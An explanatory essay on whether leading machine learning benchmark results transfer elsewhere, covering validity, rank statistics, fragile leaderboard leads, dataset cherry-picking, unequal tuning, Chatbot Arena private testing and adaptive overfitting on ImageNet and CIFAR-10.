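# Do leading machine learning benchmark results transfer to other applications?

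## What is a benchmark ranking, and what is it taken to show?

In machine learning, researchers build computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A researcher who proposes a new method usually supports it with the program's score on a set of examples that other researchers have also used. A benchmark is the fixed combination of task, dataset and metric that produces this score. A leaderboard is a public list of entries ranked by benchmark score, and "state of the art" (SOTA) means the best score so far or the method that holds it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of benchmarking, that the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on beating the state of the art.

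Outsiders read the same lists to decide which method to use. For a hospital, or an ecologist with a large collection of moth photographs, the top of a leaderboard is an obvious place to look. Whether this is a sensible way to choose depends on what they infer from the ranking, and people tend to confuse several different inferences.

### How a ranking comes about

MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, is small enough to illustrate the whole procedure. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with the correct digit. A learning algorithm works through the training images and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. The result is a model. The researcher then runs the model on the test images, which played no part in training, because a model could get a perfect score on the training images by memorising them.

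A metric turns the model's answers into a single number. For MNIST the metric is the error rate: a wrong answer counts 1, a right answer counts 0, and the score is the average. More generally,

score = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f is the model, x an input, y its label, ℓ the penalty for the difference between answer and label, and n the number of test items.

The last step is to sort the models by score. LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website, and the textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, reproduces it as it stood on February 2, 1999. A plain linear classifier got 12.0% of the digits wrong. A nearest-neighbour method, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training images, got 5.0% wrong, but only 2.4% if the researchers first straightened the slanted digits. The leader, a combination of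 small neural networks, got 0.7% wrong, against 0.8% for the two runners-up, a difference of ten digits on 10,000 images. The nearest-neighbour method's rank depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the images, so a leaderboard entry reflects the whole procedure and not just the algorithm.

Many newer benchmarks cover several tasks and combine the scores, usually by taking the arithmetic mean. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that a few outlier tasks can dominate the mean. Suppose method P scores 80, 80 and 50 on three tasks and method Q scores 78, 78 and 70. Q has the higher mean, 75.3 against 70, although P is better on two of the three tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses an alternative, the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. P ranks first by that rule, with the same scores.

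### Where the practice came from

Machine learning benchmarks have a forerunner in computer purchasing, where buyers ran the same benchmark program on several machines to decide which to buy, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, date the habit of using datasets as benchmarks in machine learning to the 1980s, though there were isolated earlier precedents. Bill Highleyman, for example, who worked on handwritten characters around 1959, mailed a dataset to colleagues.

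Benchmarking took hold in speech recognition. Funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence research that promised more than it delivered, and Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed to judge projects by their results on shared data. David Pallett recorded in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that in the first round, in March 1987, the company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers. Scoring also caused trouble, because BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words and the official word list had it as one.

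For June 1988 the organisers chose a single set of 300 sentences from twelve speakers, so that everyone would be tested on the same material, and they distributed common scoring software. Eight of the twelve speakers also appeared in older development data, so several researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. This setup had everything a modern benchmark has except a public leaderboard. By early 1989, four research groups had taken part in the early rounds and the organisers expected two more, according to a progress note from NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests.

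The format then spread to other fields. ImageNet, the best-known case, was a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by about 11 percentage points and set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Language models, which developers train to predict text and people use for all kinds of work, have their own leaderboards. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that technology executives began telling shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that developers now create and solve such benchmarks at a steady pace.

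### Methods and finished models

Classic benchmarks rank methods, but language model leaderboards rank finished models. A method is a procedure for producing a trained model, such as an architecture with its training recipe. In a classic benchmark, each team trains its method on the same data, so a difference in scores should come from the method. Language model developers each train on different, often secret, text, so a high score may reflect a better method, more data, or extensive training on material like the test.

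Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not. The essay's remedy is to prepare every model equally by training it further on the same set of examples from the task before testing it. This further training, called fine-tuning, makes the comparison fairer without the expense of training every model from scratch.

How much the confusion matters depends on the reader's plans. Somebody who wants to retrain the winning architecture on their own moth data needs a ranking of methods. A ranking of finished models could easily mislead them, because they won't have the winner's secret training data. Readers who only want to use a finished model need not worry much about whether its ability comes from the architecture or the data. The exception is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, because a model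 can then score well by recalling answers, which doesn't help it with new questions.

### What people infer from a top rank

Take a method that leads on ImageNet. At least four claims might follow from the lead:

- It will also do best on new photographs of the same 1,000 categories.
- It will do best on another dataset, such as the ecologist's moths, after retraining on that data.
- The model it produced will be the best starting point for a different task, such as writing captions, after fine-tuning.
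- It will serve somebody's purpose best, for instance by giving moth counts good enough to base a conservation plan on.

Each claim can fail while the ones above it hold. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on flawed evaluations, sets out the reasoning that is supposed to link these claims. A new algorithmic idea yields a trained model, the model gets a test score, and the score is an improvement over existing methods. These steps all happen within one benchmark. The reasoning then jumps to others applying the method to real problems, with their own data and metrics, and making progress there.

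Liao and colleagues call problems with the steps within a benchmark failures of internal validity. These include differences between implementations, faults in the test set, repeated reuse of the test set, and comparison with weak or badly tuned baselines. In machine translation, for example, papers often omit the settings they used for BLEU, the standard automatic metric. Changing those settings can move a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one translation leaderboard was 0.14.

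External validity is the degree to which a benchmark finding holds outside that benchmark. It can fail because of a mismatch in datasets or in metrics. Chest X-ray classifiers are an example of a dataset mismatch. Most of the training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung. The classifiers reached high accuracy by detecting the drain, so they did badly on untreated patients, for whom detection mattered most.

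Liao and colleagues also separate two kinds of transfer. Algorithm transfer means that a particular method's advantage carries over to another dataset, as when ResNet, an image network, beat the older VGG on both ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Learning problem transfer means that, across all methods, progress on one dataset generally goes along with progress on another. A field can have plenty of learning problem transfer and still contain a method whose lead vanishes elsewhere. Liao and colleagues expect more transfer between problems that are close together, which is plausible, but closeness is a matter of judgement until somebody measures it. Researchers often have little chance to find out how well results transfer because they test on few datasets. In a sample of 103 benchmark papers from major conferences, more than 65% used three or fewer.

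Freiesleben and Zezulka approach the same gap through psychological testing, where researchers have long routinely asked what they can conclude from a test score. They argue that validity applies to an inference drawn from a benchmark rather than to the benchmark itself, so the same ImageNet score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. They distinguish five inferences and give sufficient conditions for justifying each.

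| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The test score or rank is also the expected one on new data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, form a random sample from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The score or rank holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and datasets; the metric is informative about other metrics |
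| Conceptualization | The score or rank holds for the task in the abstract | The benchmark problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects doing it well |
| Predictability | The best score reached is close to the best possible | The models are varied and the data plentiful; the relevant features are in the data |
| Decision | A rule based on the scores is right for a given purpose | The rule reflects what the outcomes are worth, is fair across subgroups, and does no wider harm |

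The claim about new photographs is a generalization. The claims about retraining and fine-tuning are extrapolations, and the one about fine-tuning usually extrapolates further. To support a claim of usefulness, the conditions in the decision row must hold as well as those in the other rows. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed condition is a reason to examine the conclusion more closely, but it doesn't prove the conclusion false.

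Some of them are easy to violate without noticing. ImageNet's competition metric counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. A model shown a miniature schnauzer that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, though few people would say it had a good grasp of the picture.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, such as "reasoning", and criterion validity if its score predicts an outcome that matters in its own right, such as performance in actual use. Neither gets much attention. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, although their scores influence which systems people adopt. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered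 technical performance and only 15% combined it with an evaluation centred on human users.

### Scores and order

The table's "score or rank" covers two kinds of transfer that differ greatly in practice. Score transfer means that a method gets about the same score on the new data. Ranking transfer means that the methods keep their order, even if their scores change. For example, three methods might have accuracies of 90, 88 and 85% on a benchmark, and 78, 75 and 71% on new data. The scores fall by 12 to 14 points, but the order stays the same. If the accuracies are instead 90.2, 90.1 and 90.0% on the benchmark and 90.0, 90.1 and 90.3% on new data, the order reverses even though no score changes by more than 0.3 points. This can easily happen once a benchmark saturates and the leading methods have nearly equal scores. Choosing between methods requires ranking transfer, while promising a client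 an error rate below 5% requires score transfer. Hardt considers the order of methods the main thing benchmarks have to offer.

Order needs a measure of its own, and the common one is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Take five methods that rank A B C D E on one task and B A C E D on another. Five methods make ten pairs. A and B have swapped places, and so have D and E, while the other eight pairs stand as before. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

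τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. It is tempting to read 0.6 as "60% agreement", which is too pessimistic. If there are no ties and p is the share of pairs that agree, the share that disagree is 1 − p, so

τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and therefore p = (1 + τ) / 2.

With a tau of 0.6, if two of the five methods are picked at random, there is an 80% chance that the one that does better on the first task also does better on the second. With a tau of 0, the chance is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

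Another rank correlation, Spearman's rho, compares each method's position on the two lists. For the same two orders it is 0.8, so a rho from one study is not directly comparable with a tau from another.

Both coefficients describe the whole list, but a person picking a single method cares mostly about the top of it. In the example, the winner changed from A to B even though tau was fairly high. If the second order had been A E D C B, tau would have been −0.2, but A would still have been the right choice. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If B is best but leads by only a tenth of a point, choosing A instead makes almost no difference.

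## Is the top method really ahead on its own benchmark?

A benchmark winner that does no better than its rivals on other data may never have had a real advantage that could transfer. A lead can come from luck with the test items, a favourable choice of tasks, tuning one method harder than the others, or submitting many versions and publishing only the best. There is no reason to expect such a lead to reappear on other data.

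### Luck with the test items

Suppose model A gets 90% of 1,000 test items right and model B gets 91%. The items are a sample from a much larger pool of possible items, and a different sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n items,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 0.95 points for A and 0.90 for B. If the two models faced separate, independent samples, the variances add up:

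SE of the difference = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 1000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

B's lead of one point is smaller than its standard error. Two equally good models would score at least a point apart almost half the time. The MNIST leader of 1999 was ahead by 0.1 points, which was also less than the standard error, about 0.12 points by this formula.

Most benchmarks test all models on the same items, and this usually narrows the error. Hard items tend to defeat every model and easy items none, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. What remains are the items on which the models disagree. Let a be the share of items that only A gets right and b the share that only B gets right. B's lead is b − a, and

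paired SE = √((a + b − (b − a)²) / n)

If B alone is right on 30 of the 1,000 items and A alone on 20, the standard error is 0.7 points and B's lead is 1.4 standard errors, which is still weak evidence. If the counts are 12 and 2, the standard error is under 0.4 points and the lead is 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. The accuracies are 90% and 91% in both cases, so a reader can't tell the cases apart from the accuracies alone. Two models with independent errors would disagree on about 172 items, and the paired formula would then give a standard error of 1.3 points, the same as before. Pairing increases the standard error only if the models disagree more often than that.

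### The best of many scores

A leaderboard has many entries, and people look at the top one. Imagine twenty models that all have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, with independent errors on 1,000 items. Their scores will scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and one of them will come first. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

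90 + 1.87 × 0.95 ≈ 91.8%

Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 90%, make independent errors, and are tested on the same 1,000 items. On average, the winner will score about 1.8 points above its true accuracy by chance alone. With a hundred such models, the gap grows to about 2.4 points. It shrinks if the models make similar mistakes. If any two of the twenty disagree on only 50 items, the winner scores about 0.9 points above the average entry. The winner's expected score on new items is still 90%, so a leader's score can drop on fresh data even without overfitting from repeated use of the test set.

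### Leads that rest on a few tasks

On a benchmark with several tasks, a lead in the mean score may be spread across the tasks or come from only a few of them. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined this on ten public leaderboards, using results up to the end of 2025. Oh took the top 20 models on each leaderboard (14 on the two for forecasting), formed every possible pair, and applied three tests to the model with the better mean score:

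- **Effect size.** This is the average gap between the two models divided by the standard deviation of the gap across tasks, a ratio known as Cohen's d. The model fails if the ratio is 0.2 or less, meaning that the average gap is at most a fifth of the usual variation from task to task.
- **Win rate.** This is the share of tasks on which the model is ahead. It fails at 60% or less.
- **Breakdown point.** This is the smallest share of tasks that one has to delete, starting with the model's best, before the other model has the better mean. It fails at 20% or less.

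Suppose a model leads by 12 points on one of ten tasks, leads by 1 point on four and trails by 1 point on five. Its mean lead is 1.1 points and its effect size is 0.28, so it passes the effect size test. But it fails the other two tests, because it wins on only half the tasks and falls behind when the task with the 12-point lead is removed.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the leading model fails at least one test. The percentages below are shares of all pairs.

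| Leaderboard | Subject | Tasks | Fails effect size | Fails win rate | Fails breakdown point | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| Open VLM | Image and text | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
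| TabArena, regression | Tables of data | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Tables of data | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Tables of data | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

In total, 891 of the 1,702 comparisons (52%) were fragile. The ten rows aren't all independent, since three come from TabArena and two from TSFM-Bench. The two TSFM-Bench rows have the same models and datasets and differ only in the metric. The rate is higher for squared error, probably because squaring gives a few badly forecast datasets a large weight in the mean.

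Fragile pairs are most common at the top of the list. On HELM MMLU, Oh found that 53% of the pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. This is partly because extending the list to 60 adds pairs that differ by a lot, such as first and fiftieth, while the first and second models differed by only 0.07 points. Variation from task to task doesn't shrink just because two models have nearly the same mean, so it easily outweighs such a small gap. This matters because claims to the state of the art are about the pairs at the top. A narrow lead can still be solid if the model is slightly ahead on nearly every task.

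Under Oh's rule, a comparison is fragile if it fails any one test, but this strictness matters less than one might expect because the failures overlap. On every leaderboard, the share of comparisons that fail at least one test is at most 11 percentage points higher than the share that fail the hardest one. The hardest test is the breakdown point on eight of the ten leaderboards, and its threshold is demanding. If the gaps across tasks follow a normal distribution, deleting the best fifth of them lowers the mean by 0.35 standard deviations, so a model needs an effect size above 0.35 to pass, well above the official threshold of 0.2. On 57 tasks, an effect size of 0.3 puts the mean lead about 2.3 standard errors above zero. Most statisticians would accept such a lead as real, but it would still be fragile under Oh's rule.

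On small benchmarks, Oh's three tests are more lenient than the Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired results. In speech recognition, 54% of pairs passed all three of Oh's tests, but only 9% differed significantly on the Wilcoxon test, because eight tasks are too few for most differences to reach significance. Lowering Oh's win-rate threshold to 50% changes little, and 35% to 75% of pairs are still fragile. Oh writes that the fragile share stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds, but this can't be right, because it is below 50% on four of them with the default thresholds.

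"Fragile" is therefore better read as "not general" than as "not real". The overall order is a poor guide for someone who wants a model for chemistry questions, because a few other subjects may have decided it. But someone whose work resembles the whole mix of tasks can reasonably go by the mean, as Oh accepts. Adding more tasks of the same sort would not remove the problem, because more tasks give a better estimate of how much the gap varies but don't reduce that variation. With only 7 of the 57 MMLU subjects, 30% of pairs were fragile, compared with 39% with all of them.

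### Choosing the tasks and the rivals

If models rank differently from task to task, whoever chooses the tasks influences which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated known leaderboards with some of the tasks left out. SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks, and the 70 possible sets of four produced six different winners among about 55 models. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 80% of pairs of models. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

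A method's rank can also depend on how its scores are averaged. In a collection of 46 Atari games, programs beat human scores by orders of magnitude on a few games, such as Atlantis, and these dominate the mean. Researchers increasingly report the median instead, but Dehghani and colleagues found that the seven methods they compared ranked differently by median than by mean.

The designers of SuperGLUE at least fixed their tasks before the later models existed. Authors who pick datasets for a paper may already know the results. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's rank. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on a common pool of datasets and looked for the subset most favourable to each method. With four datasets, a typical number in this field, they could make 46% of the methods (six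 of thirteen) look like the best and 77% look like one of the top three. With six datasets, they could still get 77% into the top three. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset, and either could be made to rank first by choosing five favourable datasets. The rank of ETS, an older statistical method, varied much less.

These figures show what selective authors could do, not how often they do it. But honest authors who use few datasets run a similar risk of naming the wrong winner. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers that risk by about 40%.

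*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying time series, shows how selective testing can make a bad method look good. It introduces a deliberately useless method that throws away the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets that the authors picked to favor it, but it was plainly a bad idea on the archive as a whole. The paper adds that an outsider has essentially no way to know whether a paper's authors chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

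Even the choice of rivals can change the order at the top. This happens with the mean win rate, where a model's score depends on how many of the others it beats. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
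| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, models A and B tie with ten pairwise wins each, and C has seven. Then model D is added. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A, B and C within each task hasn't changed.

Zhang and Hardt connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950s result about voting, by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark combines only the models' rankings on at least three tasks and must handle any possible set of rankings. Suppose too that a model ahead on every task is ahead overall, and that no single task dictates the result. The theorem implies that the overall order of two models must then sometimes depend on which other models are present.

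Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven win-rate benchmarks and used an optimiser to find which of the remaining models, when added, would reorder them most. On more than half the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list of top models. These are worst-case results, and some of the lists were short. Seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and a move of two places counted as half the list.

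Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since a new entry doesn't change the other models' means. But the mean depends on how widely the scores are spread on each task. When Zhang and Hardt reduced the spread on some tasks by simulating random labels, the overall order of the models changed, even though their order within each task stayed the same. The changes were largest on benchmarks where the models' order varied most from task to task. A benchmark with varied tasks covers more uses, but its overall ranking is less stable.

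### Unequal tuning

Even on one task with plenty of test items, a comparison is unfair if researchers put more effort into one method than the others. They must choose settings for every method, such as how fast the model learns, and they tend to spend more time on the settings of their own. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups repeated well-known comparisons with equal effort for all methods.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the standard language model architecture of the time, the LSTM from 1997, with two newer designs that had overtaken it on the benchmarks. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other, called NAS, came from an automated search over thousands of designs. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of adjustable parameters and used the same automatic tuner to choose their settings.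 They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Architecture, 24 million parameters | Penn Treebank | Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| NAS | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network | 62.2 | 75.6 |

The old architecture, the LSTM, came first on both datasets. An LSTM of the same size had scored 78.4 on Penn Treebank in 2014, so better training and tuning improved the score by 20 points, while the three architectures differed by only 4. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable on these datasets. All the gaps in the table are larger than that. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, and the LSTM and the highway network tied on a third dataset, of single characters. But a second group independently found much the same in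 *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where a carefully tuned plain LSTM also beat the published state of the art on Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading way to generate images. Researchers had proposed many variants and claimed that each was an improvement. Lucic and colleagues gave the variants the same architecture and searched for good settings on four datasets. Most variants reached similar scores if the search was long enough, and the team found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. Which variant scored best depended on how much computation went into the search, so if a paper reports only its best score, that score may mostly reflect how much computing power was available to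 its authors.

A third case is metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together, for example to search a photo collection. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods, but Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, judged the real improvement over the years "marginal at best". One widely cited paper had built its method on a newer image network than its competitors used. On a benchmark of bird photographs, that network scored 48.7% before any metric learning, against 41.1% for the older one, so much of the reported gain probably came from the network. Most papers also used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned the methods on separate data, most methods performed about equally well.

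Anyone who chose one of these methods for its published lead would probably have seen the lead disappear and blamed their own data. All three studies are old by machine learning standards, and their methods are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still have an incentive to tune their own method more than the ones they compare it with.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The most public dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of language models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

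Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and publishing the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. This is the best-of-twenty problem again, except that all the entries come from one company. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

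To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, they estimated that choosing the best of 20 versions adds about 50 points, though elsewhere the paper gives about 100 points for only ten versions.

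LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen this number arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. They pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. They also said that any developer may test privately, under a policy public since March 2024. They promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

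The operators are right that a 17-point difference between identical copies is ordinary noise when each score has a margin of about 20 points either way. But noise of that size also means that picking the best of several scores can substantially inflate the result. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score some 20 points too high. New votes would gradually correct this, as LMArena argues, but most of the publicity comes in the first days after a release. Simon Willison complained on his blog that the operators' first replies, on social media, did not address the main point, that companies could withdraw their weaker scores before anyone saw them.

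More votes don't solve the problem when the privately tested versions really differ. LMArena considers it good if private tests help a company find its best model, but these tests identify the model that Arena visitors like best, which may not be the best at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests drawn from the Arena, with a language model as judge. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes and so can't show what would happen on the Arena itself.

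## Do leaders keep their lead on fresh data for the same task?

Chance can put the wrong model first even if everybody uses a test set only once. In practice, researchers reuse the same test set for years, keeping the ideas that raise the score and dropping the rest. Nobody trains on the test items directly, but this selection gradually fits the methods to them. Researchers call the resulting inflation of scores adaptive overfitting. If it were severe, the leaders on old benchmarks would be ahead because of the quirks of a few thousand test items, and they would lose their lead on new items of the same kind.

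### What reuse can do in theory

Suppose researchers fix k models before anyone sees a score on the n test items. The chance that at least one score misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test items, the error ε is 2.3 points for a thousand models and only 3.0 points for a million. It grows with the square root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of models and n is the number of items, so a test set of this size could be used for a very long time.

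The guarantee fails if the choice of models depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. A participant in a two-class competition submits k lists of random labels for the n test items. Each list gets about half the items right, some slightly more by luck. The participant keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and labels each item by majority vote among them. The vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 test items, the vote would score about 61% by a normal approximation, but only 50% on new items. By comparison, the margin of error on 4,000 items for a thousand models fixed in advance would be 3.6 points.

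### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell participants less. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
2. A participant submits a model, and the organiser computes its error rate on the test set.
3. If the error is lower than the participant's best published error by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step.
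4. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best error again, whatever the new one was.

If the Ladder leaderboard moves in steps of one point and its best published error is 10%, a submission with an error of 9.4% still shows as 10%, and one with 8.8% shows as 9%. The published error can fall only about a hundred times, so participants can't collect thousands of small hints about the test data. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test examples, the gap between the best published score and its true value grows at worst with roughly the cube root of (log k)/n, even if participants try to cheat. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap can grow with √(k/n). The proof covers only the best score so far, because the Ladder doesn't report the others. The Ladder also works less well against people with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the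 amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that uses the paired standard error of the difference between two submissions. They replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo quality competition under this rule, and the top ten hardly changed. This suggests that ordinary participants had not been exploiting the leaderboard much. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because researchers who only ask whether a new method clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

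### New test sets for old benchmarks

The direct way to look for adaptive overfitting is to build a second test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had tuned methods on both benchmarks for almost a decade.

For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 new pictures from the original's larger source collection and matched the search keywords within each category. Two team members did the labelling, which students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 photographs and marked those that showed, for example, a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The share who marked it is its selection frequency, a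 rough measure of how easy the object is to recognise. The team then chose ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original test photographs.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test images, but every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
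|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The ImageNet leader did lose first place, but only to a model with the same accuracy to one decimal.

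The drop could have come from three places: luck in sampling the new pictures, adaptive overfitting to the old ones, or a systematic difference between the two sets. Sampling luck is worth only about a point either way. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their old scores the most, and their gains should shrink on new pictures. The fitted lines run the other way:

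- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

With these slopes, each extra point on the old test set went with 1.69 or 1.11 extra points on the new one. A slope below one would have meant that part of each gain did not carry over. The team concluded that the new pictures were harder. They could not rule out that reuse of the old test set had inflated all the old scores by the same amount, but that would not change the models' ranking.

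The slopes can exceed one even if newer models cope no better with change. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the pictures become harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, but classifiers near 100% lose the fewest percentage points, which produces a slope above one. The first and last CIFAR-10 models in the table fit this well, since both fall by 0.45 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. On ImageNet, the leader, PNASNet, falls by 0.36 and the older AlexNet by 0.31. The difference could reflect a little overfitting, but not enough to change the order.

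### The dispute over the missing points

Recht and colleagues knew that the choice of photographs greatly affected accuracy. They built two further ImageNet test sets from the same pool, with easier photographs. Compared with the original test set, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and rose by 2.1 points on the set with an average of 0.93. The matched set was meant to be a fair comparison, since its photographs averaged 0.73 and the original ones 0.71, yet models lost nearly 12 points on it.

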